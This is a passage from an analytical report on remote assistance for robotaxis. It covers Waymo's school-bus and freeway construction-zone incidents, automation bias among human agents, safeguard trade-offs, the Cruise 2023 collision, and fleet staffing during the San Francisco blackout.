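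The fix did not end the violations. Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. But School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January, well after Waymo had finished updating its cars.

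In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March.

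On 12 January the car stopped and asked for help, as the corrected software should, but the agent's wrong answer caused it to drive on. Testing the software around buses would not have caught this failure unless the tests included wrong answers from agents. Cars that pass a bus without asking for help need a different remedy, because no agent can correct them.

Sources disagree on whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a local station that they safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than people, according to Education Week (2026). Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars might be ten times worse. School Bus Fleet mentions thousands of violations in Austin that school year, the vast majority by human drivers, but there are far more human drivers. Settling the question would require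 the number of illegal passes per encounter for both groups.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggests less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to route around stopped buses. Rerouting would also mean that agents don't have to answer the cars' questions about stopped buses.

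### When people agree with the machine too easily

The car in Austin was right to stop, but the agent told it there was no reason to. Psychologists have much more often studied the opposite mistake, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It causes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice.

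Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The aid was usually right, and the students knew the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

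Professionals make these errors too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator that displayed a false engine-fire message. Every pilot who received the message shut down the engine, although other instruments showed no fire. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared. An agent's memory of a scene could be just as unreliable, which is another reason to record the screen.

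Experience makes people less likely to follow a machine's wrong advice, but many experienced people still follow it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced group rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82% and 46% correctly. The effect is often smaller. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, pooled healthcare studies and found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

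An air traffic control experiment is closer to remote assistance. In *Automated Decision Aids* (2023), Strickland and colleagues had people judge whether pairs of aircraft were on course to come too close, with advice that was right either 75% or 95% of the time. People made more errors with wrong advice than with no advice, and the more reliable aid influenced them more. Correctly overruling wrong advice took longer than deciding without advice. An agent under pressure to answer quickly may therefore not take the extra time needed to disagree.

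Studies of drivers and passengers are harder to apply. Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, analysed 158 news reports of serious incidents involving navigation devices, including some where drivers followed directions onto unsuitable roads. News reports can't show how many other drivers noticed a bad route and didn't follow it. Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated automated drives with spoken or written explanations of the car's decisions. Some explanations were wrong, and these made people less confident in the car's driving, even though it drove the same way. So people notice some errors, at least when they can compare the explanation with what they see on the road.

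The risk of automation bias in remote assistance is probably highest when an agent approves the vehicle's own plan, as at Motional and May Mobility. If nearly every plan is good, agents learn that approving is nearly always right. Zoox shows its tacticians the robotaxi's next planned action, which carries a similar risk because they can agree with it before they have looked at the scene.

One remedy is to have the agent judge the scene before seeing the machine's plan. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar designs with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. These designs led people to follow wrong AI suggestions less often than simply showing them explanations did. People also liked the most effective designs least, so a company that selected its agents' tools by satisfaction survey might well choose a less effective one.

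### Wording the question

Waymo's question in Austin was neutral in tone, but it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. An agent who could not make out the lights might also have chosen "No". The car should respond differently in each case, and an investigator who sees only "No" in the log cannot tell which one the agent meant.

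In a clearer version, the agent would first identify the vehicle, then report the state of its red lights and stop arms by choosing "on", "off" or "can't tell". The car would stay where it is unless the agent chose "off". "Is it safe to pass?" would be a worse question because it might lead the agent to look for gaps in the traffic instead of at the lights. "Signals appear to be off, please confirm" would be worse still because it encourages automation bias.

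The tool could also require the agent to replay a few seconds of video and click on the folded stop arm as evidence before the ADS accepts "off". If a passing car has hidden the arm, the agent cannot honestly click on it, so this should turn some wrong answers into "can't tell". The benefit may shrink as the clicking becomes routine.

### Adding a second reader

Suppose cars send agents 10,000 questions about whether a school bus has active signals, and the signals are active in 1,000 of those cases. If agents miss 2% of the active signals, cars will pass 20 buses illegally. A second opinion could reduce that number.

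A second agent reads every scene that the first marked "No", without seeing the first answer, and can keep the car stopped. If the second agent also misses 2% and their mistakes are independent, only 0.4 illegal passes remain.

Independence between the two agents' errors is a strong assumption. Suppose half of the 20 misses happen because the picture is so poor that anyone would misread it. The second agent misreads those 10 too and catches nearly all of the others, so about 10 illegal passes are still missed. A different camera angle might help more than a second agent looking at the same picture.

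Experiments also give reason for caution about relying on a second person. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the computer aid had not announced and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events. The crew members worked together, though, whereas two agents in separate rooms would at least not influence each other.

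The second reading also delays cars. If agents wrongly answer "Yes" for 2% of the 9,000 inactive buses, the first agent answers "No" 8,840 times. At ten seconds each, rereading these cases adds almost 25 hours of waiting across the fleet, or about 75 minutes for each illegal pass prevented. The second agent also holds up another 176 cars unnecessarily.

The company could reduce waiting by asking for a second reading only when the first agent's "No" contradicts the ADS's own estimate. Suppose the ADS classifies the signals as probably on for 80% of the active buses and 10% of the inactive ones. The second agent then reads 898 scenes instead of 8,840, and 4.3 illegal passes remain. This keeps most of the benefit of checking every "No", with about a tenth of the waiting.

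The car could also stay stopped in those 898 cases until the bus leaves or the ADS classifies the signals as off. This would protect against both agents misreading the scene. The table compares these options using the same invented figures, assuming that a bus leaves after 30 seconds.

| Safeguard | Illegal passes left, out of 20 | Added waiting per 10,000 questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
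| Clearer wording and a "can't tell" answer | Unknown | About 3 hours, at 1 second each | An agent can be sure and wrong |
| Clicking on the folded stop arm before answering "off" | Unknown | About 12 hours, at 5 seconds each | Clicking becomes a habit |
| Second reader for every "No" | 0.4, or about 10 if half the misses come from poor pictures | About 25 hours, at 10 seconds each | Both agents see the same picture |
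| Second reader only when the ADS disagrees | 4.3, if mistakes are independent | About 2.5 hours, at 10 seconds each | Misses buses that the ADS also misjudges |
| Staying stopped when the ADS disagrees | 4 | About 7 hours, at 30 seconds each | A parked bus could hold the car indefinitely |

For school buses, clearer wording and keeping the car stopped seem the best place to start. Waiting does little harm compared with hitting a child, and the law requires the car to wait anyway when the bus's signals are on. If the bus is parked for the day, the car can request a second reading after a minute or two.

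The same default would be wrong for some other questions. A car that stays put while blocking a fire engine causes harm, so engineers have to choose the safer default for each kind of question.

### Finding the wrong answers afterwards

A wrong "No" can look like good work in a company's statistics if the agent answered quickly and the car completed its trip. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional's measures include successful completion and the time taken to resolve a request. Speed is easy to measure, but somebody has to review the video to judge whether an answer was correct.

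Random checks are unlikely to find rare mistakes. In the example above, 20 of 10,000 answers lead to an illegal pass. A supervisor who reviews 200 answers at random has about a one in three chance of finding any of them. Reviewing the "No" answers that contradicted the ADS would find them much faster. Footage from the seconds after the answer would help too, because a car that drives past a bus gets a closer view of the stop arms.

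Outside evidence is also valuable. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas in Atlanta somebody has to see the robotaxi commit the violation. A similar problem may go undetected in cities without such cameras.

Companies could also send agents **test questions** based on recorded scenes with known answers. This is much easier than staging surprises for a safety operator on the road, since no car has to act on the reply. Waymo already replays real events in its training simulations. Mixing such scenes into ordinary shifts would measure the miss rate directly. Agents would also see active buses more often, which should help if they are like the luggage searchers who missed far more targets when targets were scarce.

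The consequences an agent faces after a mistake also matter. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This supports grading agents on accuracy and being wary of speed targets.

Waymo says it decertifies agents immediately for mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations and counsels the agent, but dismisses agents whose problems persist or are severe enough. Aurora investigates why an error happened and may change its tools or procedures. Removing a careless agent makes sense, but if a school bus's stop arm was hidden or the question was ambiguous, the next agent is likely to give the same wrong answer.

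## Dealing with trouble the vehicle has not noticed

Remote assistance works only if the vehicle sends a request for help. If the ADS misclassifies a problem as ordinary driving, it sends no request, and even a careful agent cannot help. This seems to have happened in most of the cases that led Waymo to recall its cars in 2026.

The success of help on request depends on whether the vehicle's plan is right and whether its software is confident enough to carry out the plan without requesting help.

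| | Vehicle is sure | Vehicle is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle is right** | It carries on correctly. *Santa Monica, January 2026: the car stopped at once after hitting a child.* | It asks a question it didn't need to ask. *Austin, January 2026: the car stopped for a school bus, and an agent wrongly cleared it to go.* |
| **Vehicle is wrong** | It makes the mistake without asking. *Cars entering freeway construction zones or passing a police roadblock, a car misreading an officer's signals, and the Cruise collision of 2023.* | It can ask, and an agent can correct it. *Flooded road, April 2026: the car detected water that might be too deep, but drove on.* |

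The "sure" column is partly inference, since Waymo has not published how confident its software was in each case. The flooded road case also shows that engineers have to choose the right response to uncertainty, because the car was unsure but slowed down when it should have stopped.

Engineers can make cars request help more often by raising the confidence level required to proceed without it. But this also leads to more unnecessary requests, and a car that slows down on a freeway to wait for an answer creates a hazard.

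### Closed freeways in 2026

Waymo's freeway trouble that year began in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which gives Waymo's account, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Road crews had planned these closures, so a person checking the schedule could have known about them before the cars set out. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned about closures and responded to them.

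On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the ADS either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better detection would fix only the first problem, because a car that detects every cone could still drive between them to avoid another hazard.

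At least one passenger noticed the problem almost immediately. Elliot Slade told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post in which Slade described the car going through cones, swerving around trucks and speeding away from police.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. It updated its cars between 16 and 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car if it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also said it had enabled "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that entered a zone.

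The recall report does not describe that capability or state whether an agent could use it without a request from the car. If the car had to send a request first, the change would not help a car that had failed to recognise the zone. Slowing down for a possible construction zone is probably the more useful change, because it gives everyone, including the construction workers, more time.

According to Waymo's report, the company began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, puts the return in late July. The dates probably differ because the cars first drove without public passengers. Public rides resumed from 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

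The fix did not last. The recall documents that Rivers summarises list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. The last three probably involved the cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates that event to 5 November, but the recall documents point to 9 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) account in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) also supports the later date, placing the event in the week before 17 November.

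A day after the Burlingame entries, according to Rivers, a Waymo tried to get past a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before officers blocked it. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back, usually so crews can clear the road ahead. Hogan hadn't heard of the practice before moving to California and was confused the first time, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

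The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways starting 11 November and announced the order on 17 November. The order applies to both driverless testing and the public service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then halted driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. The California shutdown was the second that year, but the recall report attributes the first, in May, to Waymo's own committee, and *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports that the company called it voluntary.

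The DMV will lift its order once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Meanwhile, Nusca reports, Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This brings back the safety operator, who can react to a closed lane even if the ADS has not recognised it.

### A hidden police officer and a flooded road

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for the closed lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The second recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November.

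A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a van normally assumes the last instruction still applies. A remote agent could assume the same only if they had been watching when the officer gave the signal. An agent who connected a few seconds later would see an intersection with no officer in view. This is a good reason to let agents rewind the video, but they can do so only after the car requests help.

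A rule that the car should always obey hand signals would work badly in two cases Hogan points out. The person waving the car through a red light might not be a police officer, or an officer might direct the car onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive.

The flood case happened on 20 April, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that an empty Waymo detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The report does not mention a request to remote assistance, and no passenger was on board to complain. A person following the weather could have expected flooding before the car reached the water, though perhaps not on that particular road.

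Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather restrictions that same day, covering all 3,791 affected vehicles. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report on 6 May.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

The most serious example of a robotaxi misjudging its situation came from Cruise, which has since closed. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again and, as Nusca mentions, dragged her. The car travelled about 20 feet with her underneath, at up to about 7 mph, and she was seriously injured.

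According to the recall report that Cruise filed the following month, the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. Getting out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor side impact, but whether a stopping place is safe depends on what has just happened, and in this case a woman was trapped under the car.

Remote staff could have prevented the dragging only if the car had waited for their permission before it moved. A car that accelerates steadily from rest to 7 mph covers 20 feet in about four seconds, and the people in the simulated control room described earlier took an average of 13 seconds to respond. Even someone watching that one car continuously would have had to understand the scene and send a stop command almost at once.

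The video that remote staff received afterwards was also incomplete. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that about three minutes after the crash the car sent the remote assistance centre a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. One of the contractors Cruise sent to the scene noticed marks on the road showing that the woman had been moved, an important fact missing from the video.

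California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a similar collision.

### Moving a car after a crash

A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows a better sequence. According to the preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo was driving at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone at about 8:30 a.m., having just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign on the other side of the road. She ran across the road between that vehicle and the SUV in front of it, and the Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. An earlier NHTSA summary described the SUV as double-parked.

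The car stopped almost immediately, and the girl walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

A person watching the car's cameras could not have known much sooner than the ADS that this child would run out, but could have known within seconds that the car had hit her. NTSB does not say when the agent connected or made the call. A planner could have known the day before that children would be crossing there at 8:30 on a school morning. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, so a map rule that kept cars at 15 mph around schools at drop-off time would have applied there.

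After the crash, a person checked the situation before the car moved again, a step that was missing in the Cruise case. After any collision that may involve a pedestrian or cyclist, the car should stay still until someone has accounted for everyone near it. Cameras may not show the space under the car, so an agent who can't see where the person went should not move it. On a fast road, another driver may hit the stationary car, but moving it without knowing where the person is can do far more harm.

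### Closing roads on the map

Staff can keep cars away from a hazard by closing a road on the map that the cars use, even if the software would never recognise the hazard itself. How early they can do this depends on how they learn about it:

| Hazard | Who could know first | When |
|---|---|---|
| Planned roadworks | The road agency and its contractors | Days ahead |
| Flooding | Forecasters, then local officials | Often hours ahead |
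| Fire or police incident | Dispatchers and officers at the scene | Within minutes |
| Cones moved by a work crew | The crew, or passengers in the first car to arrive | Within seconds |

California now lets local officials close an area to automated vehicles in an emergency. According to Sierra Daily News, vehicles already inside must leave, no others may enter, and a company that violates the order can lose its permit. Officials could use this power around a large fire or during a power cut such as San Francisco's in December 2025. They also need to reach somebody at the company quickly, so the state requires companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

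Map closures are most useful for keeping other cars from repeating a mistake. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one misreads a set of cones, the next will probably misread them too. Suppose six cars an hour reach a badly marked closure and all of them drive in. If staff close the road on the map ten minutes after the first entry, about one more car drives in, compared with about six if they take an hour. The recall report does not give the times between the seven Bay Area entries on 18 May, so it is unclear how many a prompt closure would have prevented.

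Closures are imprecise, though. Road crews start late, finish early and move their cones during the night, so a map that is an hour out of date may keep vehicles off an open road or allow them onto a closed one. A cautious company closes more than it needs to. In May 2026 Waymo paused its whole service in Atlanta and San Antonio because of flooding, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones* (2026).

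### Sending someone to the car

Field crews usually arrive too late to prevent an accident, but they can spot things that cameras miss, such as fluid leaking under the car or marks on the road. They can also drive a car out of a place where the ADS should not be trusted to move it.

Sending a crew to a freeway construction zone is difficult because it puts more people on foot among trucks and fast traffic. An agent should first get the car to stop somewhere out of the way, then phone the police or the site supervisor, who are already there and know which lanes are open to traffic. Companies that operate on freeways could agree on those contacts with road agencies in advance, so that an agent doesn't have to look for a phone number while a car is driving among the workers.

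### From an incident to a software change

Restricting where cars drive can take less than a day, whereas Waymo's software fixes have taken weeks:

| Problem | First incident | Restriction | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | Waymo declined the Austin school district's request for one | All cars updated by 17 November, 56 days later |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development on 6 May |
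| Bay Area construction zones | 18 May 2026 | Next day | All driverless cars updated by 29 June, 42 days later |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn | 1 October 2026 | California's order, 41 days later | Still in development in late November |

In the school bus recall, Waymo's field monitoring identified the event of 22 September, according to NHTSA, but the company did not decide on an urgent fix until 30 October. In Phoenix, Waymo's committee began its review nine days after the first car entered a construction zone, and five of the six entries happened the day before the review started. A temporary restriction after the first entry might have prevented those five, though it would have made some trips slower.

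A reasonable argument against restricting service after every incident is that companies with thousands of cars see odd behaviour every day, and most of it leads to nothing. But a car driving at speed into a work zone is serious enough to justify acting on a single case, because workers on foot have little protection and the company's other cars are likely to repeat the mistake.

Waymo also seems to have tested its freeway fixes too narrowly. Its cars in Phoenix passed ramp signs, and those in the Bay Area drove between cones from the next lane. By the autumn, cars with the updated software were entering closed lanes again. A good test would vary the signs, cones, lighting and surrounding traffic, and include police vehicles, instead of mainly replaying the incidents that prompted the fix.

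### Would it help to watch every car?

People watching every car all the time could, in principle, notice trouble that the ADS had missed, but employing them would be expensive. If 4,000 cars are on the road and each person watches ten, the company needs 400 people on duty at a time, compared with the roughly 70 agents Waymo had on duty in February 2026.

The watchers would also almost never see an incident. If those 4,000 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would drive 1.6 million hours over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo recorded 11 closed-lane incidents in that period, or one in about 145,000 hours. A person who watched one car at a time for 1,800 hours a year would see one about every 80 years. If a tenth of the driving was on freeways and the person watched only that, they would still see one only about every eight years. Mackworth's watchers missed signals that came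 12 times every half hour, so people seem unlikely to stay ready for one this rare.

Even an alert watcher would often be too slow. A car at 60 mph travels about 350 metres in 13 seconds, so constant watching would rarely keep a car out of a closed lane, though it could shorten the time the car spent there and stop other cars from following.

A more practical design has software look for signs of trouble that don't depend on the car's own confidence, and alert a person when it finds one. The software could send an alert when a car enters a road on the closure list, when it uses a lane that all other vehicles are avoiding, or when a passenger presses the help button. Police lights close behind the car, or two cars braking hard at the same spot, would also be worth checking.

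Most of these alerts would be false. If one ride in 1,000 triggered an alert, Waymo's half a million rides a week would produce about 2,900 alerts in 40 days. Even if all 11 closed-lane incidents were among them, only one alert in 260 would be real. Staff would soon learn to expect a false alarm, which is the same problem agents face when they approve one good plan after another. But at a minute each, the alerts would take about 48 hours of work in total, so a company could have two people check the serious ones and mix in recorded incidents as tests.

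Continuous watching still makes sense for short periods when the risk is unusually high, such as the first nights after cars return to freeways with new software. Staff could watch in half-hour turns, and the company could run only as many cars as they can follow. They would need a way to slow or stop a car even when it has not requested help.

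## Deciding how many people a fleet needs

A company can run a large fleet with a small team if its staff answer cars' requests instead of watching every one. If the team is too small, though, cars sit in the road waiting for answers. The right size depends on how often cars send requests, how long an answer takes and how many cars are likely to need help at once.

### What Waymo's numbers imply

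In February 2026, according to Waymo, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Over the 168 hours in a week, 70 agents supply 11,760 agent-hours, so the fleet drove about 340 miles and provided 34 rides per agent-hour.

Dividing vehicles by agents gives 43 vehicles per agent, but this overstates the load, because many of the cars are charging, parked or at a depot. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles each hour. If cars average 15 mph including stops, roughly 1,600 are driving at once, or 23 per agent. At 20 mph, roughly 1,200 are driving, or 17 per agent. These are averages over day and night, and the ratio on a busy Saturday evening must be quite different. The 70 agents also include the Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 people answer routine questions.

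The same figures set an upper limit on how much help the cars get. An agent who never paused would have 10.6 seconds for each of those 340 miles. If an answer takes 30 seconds, agents can give at most one every 2.8 miles. The true rate, which Waymo does not disclose, must be well below that, since agents take breaks and wait between requests.

The February figures are also out of date. Waymo now provides half a million rides a week. At that volume, a team of 70 would handle 43 rides per agent-hour, so Waymo has presumably hired more agents, reduced the help each ride needs, or both.

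Remote driving needs many more people, because a remote driver is busy whenever the vehicle is moving. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated replacing 250 truck drivers with 125 remote drivers, or one for every two trucks. Fewer drivers were needed because each could switch to another truck between trips. By comparison, Waymo had about one agent for every 43 vehicles in February.

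### How a queue forms

Staffing a remote assistance centre is a lot like staffing a call centre. The workload is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 vehicles on the road, each sends one request an hour that needs a person, and each request takes an agent one minute. That makes 1,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 16.7 agents constantly busy.

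The company needs more than seventeen agents, which would be enough only if requests arrived at even intervals. Five may come at once, then none for a while, and agents can't use the quiet time to work ahead.

Call centres work out how much with the Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. Call the workload A and the number of agents N. The chance that a request has to wait is

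P = X / (X + S), where X = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A)

and S is the sum of Aᵏ / k! for every k from 0 to N − 1. The average wait is then P multiplied by the handling time and divided by N − A. That last division explains why queues get bad so suddenly. As the workload approaches the number of agents, N − A shrinks towards zero and the wait shoots up.

For the fleet of 1,000 vehicles, the formula gives:

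| Agents | Time spent answering | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 67% | 4% | 0.3 seconds |
| 20 | 83% | 34% | 6 seconds |
| 18 | 93% | 67% | 30 seconds |
| 17 | 98% | 91% | 2 minutes 43 seconds |
| 16 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

Twenty-five agents is a comfortable number. Twenty may look more efficient, but an expert whom Kaplan and colleagues interviewed for their 2023 paper expected agents to answer within a couple of seconds, and 20 agents would take longer. Going from 18 agents to 17 adds more than two minutes to the average wait, so when staffing is tight, a couple of people calling in sick can cause traffic problems.

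Larger teams need proportionately less spare capacity. Five times as many vehicles would need about 101 agents, rather than 125, for the same 4% chance of waiting. A shuttle service with ten vehicles would need somebody at the desk all day, even though the work would occupy one agent for only ten minutes an hour.

The request rate is hard to forecast. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no set response for as the company deploys them to more cities. A company entering a new city should probably staff for a higher rate than it has where it already operates.

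### From desks to payroll

Keeping 25 people answering requests takes more than 25 employees because agents take breaks. At May Mobility, agents are on site for 8 hours 15 minutes, including 80 minutes of breaks, which leaves 6 hours 55 minutes of work. At that rate, about 30 people have to be on site for 25 to be answering.

Those 30 places must be staffed around the clock. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. That averages 42 hours, so covering all 168 hours of the week takes four crews, or 120 people for the 30 places. Holidays, sickness and training push the number higher. Smaller crews at night would reduce it, since fewer passengers travel then.

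Twelve-hour shifts make the roster simpler, but agents may find it hard to keep judging scenes correctly for that long. A service that adopts them should check whether agents make more mistakes in the last few hours.

### When every car needs help at once

If something makes each of the 1,000 vehicles send five requests an hour instead of one, the 25 agents will receive 5,000 requests an hour but can answer only 1,500. The backlog will grow by 3,500 requests an hour.

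The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. Although the agents work constantly throughout, some 350 cars are stuck after about eight minutes, and eventually about 700 are standing still at any moment, each for an average of 28 minutes. The other 300 drive until they need help too.

Erlang C does not account for this, because it assumes that cars run into trouble independently. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) adapts the mathematics to requests that arrive in groups, and applies it to a taxi fleet using New York taxi data and Cruise's disengagement reports. Even with batches of 500, a fleet of 1,000 cars needed at most 1,000 remote operators. This is only slightly reassuring, since an ordinary taxi company already has one driver per car.

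*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate, made with the Erlang C formula, that the United States would need 19,072 remote operators if every vehicle in the country drove itself. But a large emergency could produce 147,000 requests at once, or nearly eight per operator.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it can cross, and it waits until someone answers.

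Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's utilities commission gives the fullest account of what followed. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars coped. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some of them because its depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, agents fell behind, and some cars stayed at junctions with unlit signals, waiting for a reply. It was also getting dark by then, which may have made the signals harder to recognise, though Waymo does not give this as a reason. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

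Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and that it can't be certain in every case that the car needed help.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars, since only 829 cars were there. It also counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car by hand, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. Some of those cars were already parked out of the way.

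Where a few of the stops happened matters more than the total number. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The city had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs its Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the mayor reached Waymo's executives almost immediately, but that does not replace a working hotline. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in car requests had also delayed its answers to first responders. If the same people or systems handle both, the hotline will fail in the emergencies it exists for,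 so it should have its own staff.

### Why 70 agents fell behind

In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published that week, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday. That is an average of under 1,200 an hour over the six hours from noon to the suspension. Even if every crossing had led to a one-minute request, answering them would have taken only about 20 agents.

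That seems manageable for a team about as large as February's, but a backlog still built up. The requests may have been concentrated in the hour after 5 p.m., or each may have taken much longer than a minute because a jammed junction at night is hard to judge. The agents also had to cover the rest of the country. If 70 agents are normally busy three quarters of the time, their spare capacity equals only 17 or 18 people.

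The queue may also have been badly managed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, describes poor systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests, and thinks they can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Smith noticed that some Waymos were blocking others. If agents answer the car at the back of such a line first, it still can't move, and they have wasted a minute. Waymo has not released the request counts and handling times that would show whether poor queue management added to the delays.

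Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. Smith considered lost communications as another explanation. The blackout did knock out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Phil Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He is mostly right, since the cars did what their designers intended and the company took almost an hour to suspend the service. But making a car wait in a junction for an answer is also a software decision. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, may belong at Level 3 instead of Level 4, because it depends on someone else to resolve the problem.

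Waymo told the hearing that it had kept going so that passengers could finish their trips. PG&E's estimates of when the power would return turned out to be too optimistic. Both are understandable reasons for waiting, but the queue grew in the meantime.

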